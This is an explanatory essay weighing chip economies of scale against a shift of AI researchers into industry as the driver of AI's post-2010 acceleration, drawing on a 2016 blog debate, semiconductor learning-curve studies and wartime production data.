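# Economies of scale in hardware or a change in research incentives: which drives AI progress?

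## The 2016 exchange and the two explanations

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do tasks that otherwise take human intelligence, such as recognising a face or translating a letter. The field dates from the 1950s, and its pace changed around 2010. One measure of the change is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train an AI model. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) covers 121 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. Training compute doubled every 17 to 29 months in the early decades, and every 4 to 9 months after the turn to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers.

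Some explanations attribute this speed-up to cheaper computing. Video-game players and other consumers bought so many fast chips that the price of computing fell, and AI researchers could finally afford enough of it. Others attribute it to a change in incentives for researchers, many of whom left universities for companies that paid them for different results.

People debated the two explanations in August 2016, in a few comments under a blog post. Nobody had much data, but the exchange made the difference between the explanations clear.

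### Hall's "phase change"

The blog post was a response to the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall. In *The coming AI phase change*, Hall (2016) used "phase change", the physics term for a switch of state such as water freezing, to describe AI research switching to a faster mode of growth.

Hall was arguing with Robin Hanson, an economist who saw no such switch. Hanson had been asking researchers with twenty years' experience in a subfield of AI how far it had come towards human-level ability in that time. *AI Progress Estimate* reports a typical answer of 5 to 10 percent of the way, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, there would be at least a century to go. Hanson also doubted that extra money would help much. He argued that twice as many researchers would probably write twice as many papers but make far less than twice the useful progress.

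Hall granted the point about money. He expected the difference to come from research moving out of universities and into companies. He had worked in both, and saw more emphasis in companies on "getting results" and less on "looking clever". His example was the DARPA Grand Challenge, a driverless-vehicle race run by the US defence department's research agency. The best vehicle managed 7.3 miles in March 2004, and five vehicles finished a 131.2-mile course in October 2005. When Hall called this a major advance at a conference the next month, another AI researcher disagreed, saying that the teams had only combined known techniques of sensing, control and navigation in new ways. Hall replied that most technological progress consists of such combinations.

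The story is good evidence that academics and engineers count different things as achievements. It is weaker evidence about companies, because a government agency put up the $2 million prize and a team from Stanford University won it. The prize changed what the team was rewarded for, but its members still had the same employer.

An incentive shift here means a change in what earns a researcher money, promotion or esteem. In AI, it usually comes from a move from a university to a company. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a study from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, finds that researchers who leave academia for good write 65% fewer papers a year and take out 530% more patents afterward, and that their earnings rise by 63% relative to similar people who change jobs within academia. Some of them may have moved because they already wanted to do different work, so the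 new employer may not have caused the whole difference.

Besides incentives, Hall's explanation included weak hardware and a feedback loop between funding and results. He modelled the loop on aviation. Almost no money went into aircraft before 1910. Then people saw that aeroplanes worked, money and talent poured in, and by the end of the 1920s Pan American was flying scheduled international services. He thought AI would go the same way, with results attracting money that produced more results. He also blamed AI's slow progress in the past partly on hardware, because academics had too little funding and put their ingenuity into fragile methods that could run on very weak machines.

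### The comment and the reply

*AI Phase Change?* (2016) appeared on the Bayesian Investor Blog on 28 August, ten days after Hall's post. The blogger took Hall to mean that AI had accelerated about a decade earlier, and wondered why Hall's title included the word "coming". Hall had written that AI research might be on the cusp of a change. A decade was roughly the age of two things he looked back on, the 2005 race and his own book *Beyond AI*. The timing matters because AI researchers in 2006 had different chips and mostly different employers from those they had in 2016.

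The blog's author thought it quite likely that something important had happened, at least to the rate at which AI was affecting people, but found it less clear whether AI was also approaching human intelligence any faster. The author looked for other industries that had gone through a similar change and found few signs of one. Solar cells showed only weak signs around 2007, and universities may never have dominated that industry anyway. Hypertext, the linked text of the web, spread extremely fast in the early 1990s, but the software had hardly become more powerful. One commenter disputed this, arguing that the links were no more sophisticated than before but had become far more useful as more people used them. The author ended by asking which other industries to look at.

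A commenter named Chris suggested computers. At Xerox PARC, the photocopier company's research laboratory in California, special hardware had once been worth building because it let researchers explore what would be possible when everyone had that much computing power. That changed after the personal computer arrived, because a machine that would never sell in commercial quantities could not compete beyond its first release. Chris thought the same had happened in graphics. Silicon Graphics, which made expensive workstations, stayed ahead for a long time but could not keep up once graphics chips for games became popular. Chris thought phones were bringing cameras close to the same point.

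The blog's author replied that these cases might be relevant if economies of scale were behind AI's take-off. But the author took Hall's most important point to be that research incentives had shifted, since industry has more reason than academia to work on questions that matter. In computers and cameras, any such shift had happened well before either the author or Hall was born.

The reply is logically sound. PARC belonged to a company both before and after the personal computer, so its researchers' incentives stayed roughly the same while production volumes grew enormously. Chris's story is therefore a fairly clean example of scale having an effect without a change in incentives, which is also why it can't be used to test Hall's claim.

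But the reply leaves out that deep learning took off on descendants of the games chips that overtook Silicon Graphics. Those chips were early graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. So the graphics case, which Chris offered as a parallel to AI, is also part of AI's history. The blog's author later gave hardware a good deal of weight too, and in another post was about 60% confident that the availability of computing power would matter most for the speed of AI's take-off.

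### What each explanation predicts

Economies of scale are a fall in the cost of each unit as a manufacturer produces more units. The main reason is fixed cost, a cost that does not depend on how many units the manufacturer makes, such as designing a chip or building the factory. Suppose a design costs $100 million. If the firm sells 100,000 chips, each one has to carry $1,000 of that cost, and if it sells ten million, each carries $10. (The learning curve, a related regularity, ties the fall in cost to the number of units ever made.)

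Chip buyers care about price-performance, the computing speed that one dollar buys. Training compute depends on both price-performance and spending, so it can grow quickly when budgets grow, even if chips improve at an ordinary rate. Only the growth that comes from cheaper chips can count in favour of the economies-of-scale explanation.

If scale dominates, AI speeds up when some other mass market makes chips cheap, and it does not matter who does the research. Universities and companies should gain together, and the winning methods should be those that happen to suit the cheap chips. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) named this effect, in which a research idea can win because it fits the available hardware and software, without being better than its rivals. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) treats deep learning as an example, "riding the GPU wave" at the time of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition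 network. Three researchers at the University of Toronto built AlexNet and trained it on two gaming GPUs, which fits the scale explanation well.

If research incentives are the main driver, AI progress should speed up when researchers and money move, even in years with no unusual change in chips. Companies should also progress faster than universities that use the same chips.

Forgetting that last condition makes the most striking figures look more decisive than they are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites a fall in the academic share of large-scale models from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023. By 2024, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), industry produced nearly 90% of notable models, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks them, identified none from academia. But the companies had far more chips than the universities, so a university laboratory with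 ideal incentives and a university budget would have dropped out of these counts as well. Supporting the incentive explanation would require evidence that companies get more out of a given amount of compute than universities do.

The profit motive is hard to classify under either explanation. A firm that buys a hundred thousand chips because it expects a profit is responding to an incentive of its own, but Hall's claim was about what researchers inside the firm choose to work on. A company could in principle buy the chips while its researchers kept choosing work that makes them look clever.

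A third possibility is that a growing market causes both changes. More customers for AI mean more chips sold, which makes chips cheaper. They also give companies more reason to hire researchers and direct them towards products (economists call this a market-size effect). *AGI Timelines* (2016), posted on the same blog two months before the exchange with Chris, raised a similar doubt about a claim of Hanson's. Hanson had noticed that gains from better algorithms run surprisingly close to the rate at which hardware gets cheaper, and he inferred that the hardware gains make the algorithmic gains possible. The post said the evidence fitted equally well with some underlying factor behind both, and gave Hanson's explanation less than a 50% chance.

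*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how such a loop works now. Access to compute leads to better models, better models attract customers and developers, and their money pays for the next round of infrastructure, including data centres. This is much like Hall's aviation loop. High fixed costs keep smaller competitors out.

If this is right, the fact that chips got cheaper while research moved to companies is poor evidence for either explanation, because a growing market would produce both changes. The useful cases are those in which only one of them changed, such as PARC and the early GPU market. Gamers were buying GPUs long before AI accounted for much of the demand, so demand for AI cannot have made them cheap.

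### Starting, sustaining and stopping

People who argue about what "drives" AI progress are often answering different questions, such as what started the acceleration, what sustains it and what would stop it. Each may have a different answer.

The date matters most in explaining how the acceleration started. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* finds no sudden jump in training compute, and its results barely change whether deep learning begins in 2010 or 2012. The answers Hanson collected over the years point to about the same time. In April 2016 Henry Kautz told him that work on language had accelerated noticeably in the last five years, and in July Jeff Legault dated the acceleration in robotics to the same five years. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* reports that 44% of Hanson's respondents saw acceleration, compared with 67% in a 2016 survey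 of AI experts. *IABIED*, a 2025 post on the Bayesian Investor Blog, plausibly attributes Hanson's early results to his having first asked specialists in probabilistic reasoning, just as neural-network researchers, who mostly met at a different conference, were noticing the change.

The incentive explanation does not easily account for an acceleration that began around 2011. Universities still produced most large models in 2012, and *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also places the intellectual foundations of generative AI in universities. The move to companies therefore seems to have come too late to have started the acceleration. Cheap GPUs are the more likely cause, but gamers had been buying them for about a decade by then, so their price alone does not explain the timing.

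Companies have a much stronger claim to have sustained the acceleration. Before deep learning, training compute grew roughly in line with Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That rate multiplies compute by about 1.4 a year, while doubling every six months multiplies it by four. If chips went on improving at the old rate, somebody had to spend a great deal more to make up the difference, and universities did not have the money. Spending figures cannot show whether company researchers also made better use of each chip.

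If the scale explanation is right, AI progress will slow when chips stop getting cheaper, for instance because sales stop growing, and it would make little difference if every researcher went back to a university. If the incentive explanation is right, progress will slow when companies lose their reason to pay for the research. *Another AI Winter?* (2019), on the same blog, considered this second possibility (an AI winter is a period in which funding and interest collapse). Its author expected companies to get faster and somewhat wiser feedback than universities do, and therefore guessed that future busts would be shorter than past ones.

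The same post called the recent growth in compute "obviously unsustainable" and took this as close to a guarantee of slower progress over the next few years. That prediction has held up poorly. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* still gives a doubling time of roughly five months for notable models. The worry is still reasonable, because no company can multiply its spending every year for ever. If budgets levelled off while chips kept getting cheaper, growth in training compute would slow towards the growth rate of price-performance, and it would be much easier to see how much of the progress had come from the chips.

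## How production volume makes chips cheaper

The simplest way volume makes chips cheaper is by spreading fixed costs over more of them. High volume also keeps large fabs (chip factories) busy, gives engineers practice in making chips that work, and brings in money for the next generation.

### Sharing the fixed costs

Call the fixed cost F, the number of chips Q, and the cost of making one more chip c. Then

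average cost = F/Q + c

Suppose, for illustration, that a chip has a fixed cost F of $500 million and a per-unit cost c of $100. If the company makes 100,000 chips, the fixed cost comes to $5,000 per chip, and the average cost is $5,100. If it makes 10 million, the fixed cost comes to $50 per chip, and the average cost is $150. A researcher who needs a dozen of these chips is much better off if millions of gamers buy them too.

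The saving shrinks quickly, though. Going from 10 million chips to 20 million lowers the average cost from $150 to $125, and going to 40 million lowers it to $112.50, but it can never fall below $100. So fixed costs explain well why a mass-market chip is cheaper than a rare one of the same generation, but not, on their own, why computing kept getting cheaper for decades after the market was already large.

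The $500 million is plausible. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, quotes a semiconductor consultant's 2012 estimate that a complex chip on the coming 14-nanometre process would cost $200 million to $500 million to design. Correcting a mistake and starting again would cost another $20 million to $50 million. Manufacturers have since moved to processes below 3 nanometres (a lower number means smaller features and a newer process), so a leading-edge chip probably costs more to design today.

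Building a fab costs far more than designing a chip. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) puts the cost of an advanced fab at $10 billion to $20 billion. The consultancy Simon-Kucher puts it at $15 billion to $20 billion, and at less than half that for the 14-nanometre generation of the 2010s. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of about $2 billion, which is roughly what a fab cost in 2004 and far too low for an advanced fab today.

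### Larger and fuller factories

A fab can make many different chips, so its cost can be shared among them. In the 1970s and 1980s, most of the big chip companies designed and manufactured their own products. In 1987 the Taiwanese government set up TSMC, a foundry, which manufactures chips that other companies design. "Fabless" companies, which design chips but own no factory, now make up roughly 90% of semiconductor firms and earn a third of the industry's revenue, according to Goldberg and colleagues.

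The foundry pools the orders of all these customers, so a small customer benefits from an enormous factory but still has to pay for its own design. Phone buyers can therefore help pay for a factory that also makes AI chips, even if no phone contains those chips.

However, an expensive factory has to stay busy to keep the cost per chip low. Suppose a $20 billion fab can process three million wafers over its life. A wafer is a silicon disc that the manufacturer cuts into many chips. At full capacity, the building and equipment cost about $6,700 per wafer. If orders fill only half the capacity, they cost about $13,300 per wafer. Real fabs do stand partly idle. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, cite industry figures in which capacity use ranged from 43% to 78% between 1978 and 1992. If nothing else had changed, the factory cost per wafer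 would have been about 80% higher in the worst year than in the best.

Goldberg and colleagues report that moving to larger wafers also cuts the cost of each chip, by about 30%. The new equipment costs more at first, so the move makes sense only for a manufacturer that can sell the extra chips. Shrinking the features on the chip is a separate improvement that comes from research into the manufacturing process, however many chips the fab sells. Making the features 30% narrower roughly doubles the number of transistors in a given area, because each transistor takes up about half as much space (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5).

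### Learning to make chips that work

A fab throws away a good part of what it makes. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, which IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield* defines as meeting all electrical and functional specifications at the end of fabrication. Processing a wafer costs about the same however many of its chips work.

When a chip first goes into production, as much as 90% of output can be faulty, and manufacturers can get this below 10% with experience. If a wafer costs $10,000 to process and holds 100 chips, each working chip costs $1,000 if ten work and $111 if ninety do. Irwin and Klenow cite an OECD estimate that problems with yield, the share of chips that work, accounted for roughly 80% of the cost of making one type of memory chip in 1982. They also cite a model in which yields on an earlier memory chip rose from about 2% in 1978 to 39% in Japan and 26% in the United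 States four years later.

The learning curve, or Wright's law, describes how costs fall with this kind of experience:

C(Q) = C1 × Q^(−b)

C1 is the cost of the first unit, Q is the total number of units ever made, and b sets how fast the cost per unit falls as Q grows. Each doubling of Q multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−b), so a 20% fall per doubling corresponds to a b of about 0.32. After ten doublings at that rate, the unit cost is 0.8^10, or about 11%, of its starting value.

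The formula sets no floor on how far experience can lower costs, unlike the saving from shared fixed costs. But ten doublings mean making 1,024 times as many units, and each doubling takes more chips than the last. A firm needs only a thousand more chips to double its experience after its first thousand, but a billion more after its first billion. For costs to keep falling at a steady rate per year, total production has to keep growing exponentially.

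The formula also makes learning look more automatic than it is. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that the learning curve comes from deliberate work on yields and costs and is not a by-product of volume. Some of the knowledge is specific to the place where engineers developed the process, so a company loses that knowledge when it moves production elsewhere. Bohn (1995) argues that a fab reaches high volume only as fast as its staff can find, diagnose and solve problems on the line. Random variation makes this hard because it can hide the effect of a real improvement. The amount of variation differed four- to tenfold among the plants Bohn studied.

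So volume gives engineers more wafers to learn from and makes each improvement worth more, but somebody still has to do the work. (Whether volume causes the whole fall in cost, or partly just accompanies it, is a harder question.)

### How fast chip makers learn

For years, people in the industry said that costs fell 28% with each doubling of total output. Irwin and Klenow traced this number through a 1983 government report to a 1974 *Business Week* article and a 1979 Commerce Department study. The study used data from a Morgan Stanley newsletter and simply compared average prices with total output from 1964 to 1975.

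Irwin and Klenow obtained quarterly figures on prices and shipments for 32 firms and seven generations of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, from 1974 to 1992. They did not have the firms' costs, so they inferred them from prices.

Prices can mislead here. The first company to sell a new memory chip has no competitors and can charge far more than the chip costs to make. When others arrive, the price drops, even if nobody has become any better at making the chip. Irwin and Klenow dealt with this by assuming that each firm chooses how much to sell while taking its rivals' output as given. In that model, a firm's price depends on its market share s:

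price = cost / (1 − s/1.8)

The 1.8 means that a 1% rise in price reduces purchases by 1.8%, which is near the middle of earlier estimates. A monopolist (s = 1) charges 2.25 times its cost, while each of ten equal firms charges about 1.06 times its cost. New competitors could therefore halve the price even without learning. "Cost" in this formula is slightly below the current production cost, because making a chip today also gives the firm experience that will save it money later.

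After this correction, costs fell by 10% to 27% per doubling, depending on the generation, and by 20% on average. Comparing prices with world output, without adjusting for mark-ups, gives a range of 16% to 24%, so the correction changed the overall picture only modestly.

They also found that firms learned from one another, though a firm learned over three times as much from making a chip itself as from another firm making one. A firm's experience is therefore roughly its own total output plus 0.3 times everybody else's. If a firm has made 10 million chips and its rivals have made 40 million, it has as much experience as if it had made 22 million chips on its own, and more than half of that comes from its rivals. Firms learned about as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones.

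Irwin and Klenow found that experience making one generation of memory chips did little to make the next cheaper to produce. The effect was marginally significant in only two of the seven generations. This is evidence against a popular claim of the time, that memory chips were "technology drivers" whose volume made later chips of all kinds cheaper. Likewise, if the lessons from making one chip mostly apply to that chip, then selling millions of old gaming chips does little to reduce the manufacturing cost of a new AI chip, unless the two share a process.

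The 20% figure has some weaknesses. Irwin and Klenow lacked data on research that firms paid for after production began, so some of the gains they attributed to practice may have come from that research. An earlier study by Gruber found no significant learning in DRAM after controlling for current output and time. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, which also uses quarterly DRAM data, finds smaller learning effects after accounting for firms making several products at once, with the strongest learning at the beginning of a chip's life.

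Goldberg and colleagues studied chips other than memory, using 17,089 responses to a quarterly survey in which fabless companies reported what they had paid foundries for wafers between 2004 and 2019. They estimated a learning rate of around 22%, close to Irwin and Klenow's average for memory chips.

Unlike the older study, however, they find that a foundry's experience with one process lowers its costs on others. The results may differ because a foundry runs many processes for many customers, while the older study looked at successive versions of a single product. If the newer result is right, making phone and gaming chips lowers the cost of AI chips more than the DRAM evidence suggests.

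Goldberg and colleagues also find a lot of learning across borders, but their evidence is less direct. The survey recorded each foundry's country but not its company, so they treated each country as a single producer. They then inferred learning between countries from the prices latecomers charged. China, for example, started selling 90-nanometre wafers at a much lower price than Taiwan and Japan had first charged, which would fit with its engineers having already learned from the pioneers. The model accounts for lower wages and constant subsidies, but a temporary subsidy at the start could also explain the low price. They add that some of this "learning" may come from better machines that everyone can buy, or from deliberate transfers of technology.

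The evidence that chips get roughly 20% cheaper with each doubling of production therefore looks fairly solid. It is much less certain how much of the learning stays inside the firm and how much carries over to other products.

### Paying for the next generation

Revenue from a large market also pays for research. Siebert and Zulehner, who also studied DRAM, base their model on the fact that firms must earn back what they spent on each new generation to survive. In 2009 the chip industry as a whole spent around $30 billion on research and development, or 17% of its revenue. A new manufacturing process costs a small company no less to develop than a large one, but at that rate a company with sales of $10 billion has $1.7 billion a year for research, while one with sales of $500 million has $85 million.

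The number of customers also affects how much a company gains from cutting its costs. Vipul Naik gave an example in a 2014 post, *Supply, demand, and technological progress*. Suppose a product costs $10 to make and research could reduce this to $5. If 30 people are each willing to pay $100, the improvement raises the company's profit by only $150, from $2,700. If 300 people are each willing to pay $10, it raises profit by $1,500, from zero. A research project that costs $1,000 makes sense only with the larger group. As a commenter objected, lower costs raise profits in either case, but with 30 customers they don't raise them enough to pay for the research.

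Companies have to make these decisions before they know what demand will be. Naik therefore thought that even a mistaken boom could have lasting benefits, as when investors in the technology bubble of 1998–2001 paid for internet infrastructure and semiconductor research that later lowered prices. He conceded that the same money might have done more good elsewhere, and he thought this probably defeated the general argument for bubbles.

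This is the market-size effect again, but here the incentive acts on chip engineers, and not on the AI researchers Hall had in mind.

### Rock's law and the scale thesis

Fabs have become increasingly expensive. Rock's law holds that the cost of chip-making tools doubles every four years. Gordon Moore, for whom Moore's law is named, credited it to Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, though some people call it Moore's second law.

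Rock's law has badly overestimated the cost of a whole fab. It predicted that fabs would cost $10 billion by 2003, but they actually cost $2 billion, the same as in the late 1990s, according to a 2003 article by Ross quoted in *Slowing Moore's Law*. Fabs had also become more productive in the meantime, processing 40 to 50 wafers an hour instead of 20.

Costs then rose again, to $3 billion by 2007, $5 billion by 2010 and over $9 billion for a TSMC fab in 2012. The price of a fab has gone from $1.5 billion in 1998 to about $20 billion now, doubling every seven or eight years before adjusting for inflation. Prices for the most expensive individual machines have doubled three times in about fourteen years, which is closer to Rock's figure. These machines cost up to $50 million in 2012, and ICLE reports a price of over $400 million for the newest lithography scanner, which prints the circuit pattern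 on the wafer.

Ross thought the cost of a fab mattered less than the cost of the transistors it made. A $100 billion fab would still be worth building if somebody could raise the money and it made transistors cheaply enough to undercut a $10 billion competitor. It would also need customers for all those transistors, and the market has room for only a few such factories. According to a 2012 presentation cited by Branwen, there were 20 manufacturers at the older 130-nanometre generation and only five at 22 and 20 nanometres. The presentation predicted a "market volume wall", with only the highest-volume products getting the most advanced technology.

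AI chips can be viable at lower production volumes than cheaper chips, because revenue matters more than the number of chips sold. At 100,000 units, the hypothetical chips described earlier cost $5,100 each, which is too expensive for a toy but acceptable to a buyer who would pay $10,000.

Branwen considers whether governments could slow down computing by regulating fabs. The essay's "scale thesis" is that the industry is concentrated because its economies of scale are overwhelming, so responding to regulation by building many smaller fabs would itself make chips more expensive and slow their development. Each small fab would have to recover its fixed costs from fewer chips and would gain less experience.

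Branwen also gives an example from the 1940s, when engineers at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton were building one of the first modern computers. They chose the 6J6, a mass-produced vacuum tube, over premium tubes advertised as longer-lasting. When they tested eighty 6J6s for three thousand hours on a vibrating plate, only six failed. Julian Bigelow, the chief engineer, concluded that tubes from the largest production lines were often more reliable than the expensive ones. Higher production volume may therefore improve quality as well as lower prices.

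The essay is convincing that higher production volume makes chips cheaper, but less helpful on how much cheaper. The shrinking number of manufacturers shows that big fabs have an advantage, but not how much more a chip from a small fab would cost. The essay may also overestimate how fast fab costs are rising. It suggests that a fab could cost more than $100 billion in the 2020s or 2030s, but at the pace since 1998 that would take until the 2040s.

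Large volumes may now do more to stop costs from rising than to lower them. Simon-Kucher says that a new chip generation no longer automatically lowers the cost of each transistor. In 2012, the consultant Branwen quotes already thought a basic circuit element might cost more at 20 nanometres than at 28.

### From lower costs to lower prices

More demand can also make chips more expensive. A new fab takes years to build, so when orders suddenly rise, buyers compete for what existing fabs can make, as in today's AI chip shortages. Naik distinguishes this short run from the long run, when companies have time to build factories and do research. If a factory for a million units costs less than a thousand times as much as a factory for a thousand units, and factories are a large part of total cost, higher demand may eventually lower prices. Economists call an industry whose long-run supply curve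 slopes down a decreasing-cost industry.

Naik's first version overstated how automatically higher production volume makes chips cheaper, and a commenter called CoItInn corrected it. A firm has economies of scale when it can lower its average cost by choosing a bigger plant. In a decreasing-cost industry, the growth of the whole industry lowers costs for the firms in it, for instance because their suppliers can charge less for large orders. The commenter gave car manufacturing as an example. A firm can have economies of scale even if the industry's supply curve doesn't slope down.

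Naik rewrote the paragraph and admitted mixing up two ideas. High fixed costs alone don't lower the long-run price, because if doubling output takes twice as much of everything, that price stays level. Naik had been assuming that larger factories also cost less per unit of capacity.

The chip industry seems to have both kinds of saving. Large fabs benefit the firms that own them. Goldberg and colleagues find that learning also spreads between countries, including through better lithography machines from shared suppliers. This is closer to what the commenter meant, since it lowers costs for competitors as well.

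These savings also differ in how long they last. If demand falls, a company can convert its factory to make something else, and the price of the original product may go back up, but the company's engineers still know what they learned. If gamers had stopped buying graphics chips in 2012, AI researchers would have lost the savings from high volume but kept most of the improvements that earlier sales had funded.

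Buyers don't necessarily get the savings. Economies of scale tend to drive out small producers, and the survivors can then charge more. Goldberg and colleagues also point out this risk. In Irwin and Klenow's model, going from ten equal firms to one raises the price from 1.06 times cost to 2.25 times. That increase would cancel out the savings from more than three doublings of cumulative production, if each doubling cut costs by 20%.

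## Does volume cause improvement or only accompany it?

The economies-of-scale explanation depends on chips having become cheap because manufacturers made so many of them. A learning curve, which plots unit cost against the total number of units ever made, can't establish this on its own. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the curve is often close to a straight line, but you also get that line if cheaper goods sell better, or if research lowers costs year after year while sales happen to be growing. In those cases, gamers' growing purchases of graphics chips would have accompanied the fall in price without doing much to cause it.

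### A learning curve without any learning

In *How useful are learning curves, really?*, Clancy imagines a solar-panel industry whose costs fall by 20% every two years for reasons unrelated to production, such as advances in basic science. Each 20% cut in price doubles demand. By 1976 the industry has made 0.4 megawatts of panels in total, by 1978 it has made 0.8, and by 1980 it has made 1.6. Costs therefore fall by 20% with each doubling of total output, about the rate for real solar panels. Yet a government that paid for extra panels in this imaginary industry would not make later ones cheaper.

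The general version takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose output Q grows exponentially at rate g, and cost C falls exponentially at rate m:

Q = Q0 × e^(gt)

C = C0 × e^(−mt)

Here t is time in years, and Q0 and C0 are the starting values. Solving the output equation for time gives t = ln(Q/Q0)/g. Substituting this into the cost equation gives

C = C0 × (Q/Q0)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with an exponent of m/g, but output has no effect on cost anywhere in the derivation. (The same holds for cumulative output, which grows at the same rate as annual output once exponential growth has gone on for a while.)

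Suppose output rises by 40% a year and cost falls by 20% a year. Then g = ln 1.4 ≈ 0.336, m = −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.223, and m/g ≈ 0.66. Each doubling of output multiplies cost by 2^(−0.66) ≈ 0.63, so cost appears to fall by 37% per doubling even if volume has no effect on cost. If output instead doubled every year and engineering still cut cost by 20% a year, the apparent learning rate would be only 20%.

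Economists call this an identification problem. Different causes produce the same data, so collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.

In real industries, experience and outside progress probably both lower costs. The economist Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, worked out what happens to a learning curve in that case. In his model, cost depends on experience Z (the number of units ever made) and on time, while demand depends on the price, which equals the cost:

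cost = c0 × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

demand = D0 × cost^(−ε) × e^(dt)

The true learning exponent is b, and a is the rate of improvement that would happen anyway. Buyers' sensitivity to price is ε, and demand grows at rate d for other reasons, such as rising incomes. If output grows exponentially, anyone who fits an ordinary learning curve to this industry will estimate an exponent of

(a + bd) / (aε + d)

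This equals b only if a is zero. Suppose experience lowers costs by 10% per doubling (b = 0.15), outside progress lowers them by 5% a year, demand grows by 10% a year, and ε is 1. The formula then gives 0.065/0.15 ≈ 0.43, which looks like a 26% fall per doubling, even though most of that fall comes from outside progress rather than experience.

A statistical analysis that includes both time and experience usually can't show which of them predicts cost, because the two rise together. Experience is a running total, so the ups and downs of production barely affect it. If a firm has made 10 million chips and makes 3 million this year instead of the expected 4 million, its total is 13 million instead of 14 million. On a logarithmic scale, the total usually climbs in nearly a straight line, just as time does. As a result, small changes in the method produce large changes in the estimates.

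### Forecasting sixty-two technologies

If volume matters more than time, a formula based on volume should make better forecasts than one based on time. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested this on 62 technologies, from beer and aluminium to transistors and memory chips, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each formula to the data up to some past date and checked its forecasts against what happened next.

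"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" starts with six formulas for predicting a technology's cost. In its version of Moore's law, cost falls at a steady rate over time, regardless of how much is produced. Wright's law uses cumulative production, and a second version of it adds a one-year lag. Goddard's formula uses only annual production, so it attributes falling costs entirely to economies of scale. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's formula combines annual and cumulative production, and Nordhaus's combines cumulative production with time.

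Wright's law made the best forecasts, but Moore's law came close. Nordhaus's formula, which includes both experience and time, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it. This is another example of the identification problem, because when experience and time are closely correlated, a formula can divide the improvement between them almost arbitrarily and still fit past data.

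For the other five formulas, the square root of the logarithmic error typically grew by about 0.025 with each further year of the forecast. For example, a forecast of the cost of household solar electricity, using Moore's law and data up to 2009, gave a central estimate of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030, the central estimate was 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. Errors also varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so the choice of technology affects forecast accuracy much more than the choice between Wright's law and Moore's law.

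The near-tie arises because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case Nagy and colleagues studied. Sahal had shown in 1979 that exponential growth in output and an exponential fall in cost together produce Wright's law, as in the derivation above. When Nagy and colleagues calculated m/g for each technology, it closely matched the learning exponent they had measured directly.

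Goddard's formula forecast significantly worse than the others over short periods, but not much worse overall. The researchers took this as a sign that learning and economies of scale both matter. That seems plausible, but the evidence is thin, because annual production rarely fell much in their data, and annual and cumulative production rise together when production grows exponentially.

A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found that Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's. When one missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

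Nagy and colleagues describe a case that could distinguish Wright's law from Moore's law. If solar panel production suddenly started growing faster, costs would fall faster under Wright's law but keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law. The extra demand would have to come from something other than lower prices, though, and their database had too few such cases.

### War production

The Second World War provided hundreds of natural experiments, events that change a possible cause for reasons unrelated to its effect. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) treats American war production as a set of them. US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the country went on to make about two-thirds of the equipment the two sides produced.

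Falling prices were not why the armed forces ordered more bombers. In 1940 price was one of twelve official criteria for placing contracts. By March 1942 there were only three. The first was speed of delivery, and price was not among them. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory."

Orders also fell when military needs changed, so experience did not rise steadily over time. The correlation between experience and time in the wartime data ranged from 0.59 to 0.86, which is still high but lower than the correlations above 0.9 in an earlier study of the chemical industry.

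Ford began making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached a peak of 400 a month in September, and had cut production drastically by the next spring. The labour needed for each car still kept falling. This suggests that costs did not depend mainly on the current rate of production, but we can't tell from the M-20 alone whether the fall came from experience or from the passage of time, because both kept increasing after September.

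To separate them, Lafond and colleagues used the equation

change in log cost = −a − b × (change in log experience)

If only time matters, costs should fall at the same rate however fast experience grows, whereas if only experience matters, they should stop falling when production stops. In the data on labour hours, which cover 152 series for aircraft, ships and motor vehicles, experience grew by about 20% a month, and b, the percentage fall in hours per unit for each 1% rise in experience, was 0.217. Experience therefore cut the hours per unit by about 4.4% a month (20 × 0.217) and the time trend cut them by a further 2.2%, so experience accounts for two-thirds of the total fall.

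They also studied 523 munitions products, using a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The handbook gave an early and a late cost for each product. A third dataset had price indices for ten branches and subdivisions of the War Department, and they used seven of these in the main comparison. The last column below converts their estimates of b into the fall in cost per doubling of experience, with the time trend removed.

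| Wartime data | Average fall per month | Share due to experience | Share due to time | Fall per doubling of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 6.6% | 67% | 33% | 14% |
| Unit cost of munitions | 0.8% | 40% | 60% | 4% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 46% | 54% | 7% |

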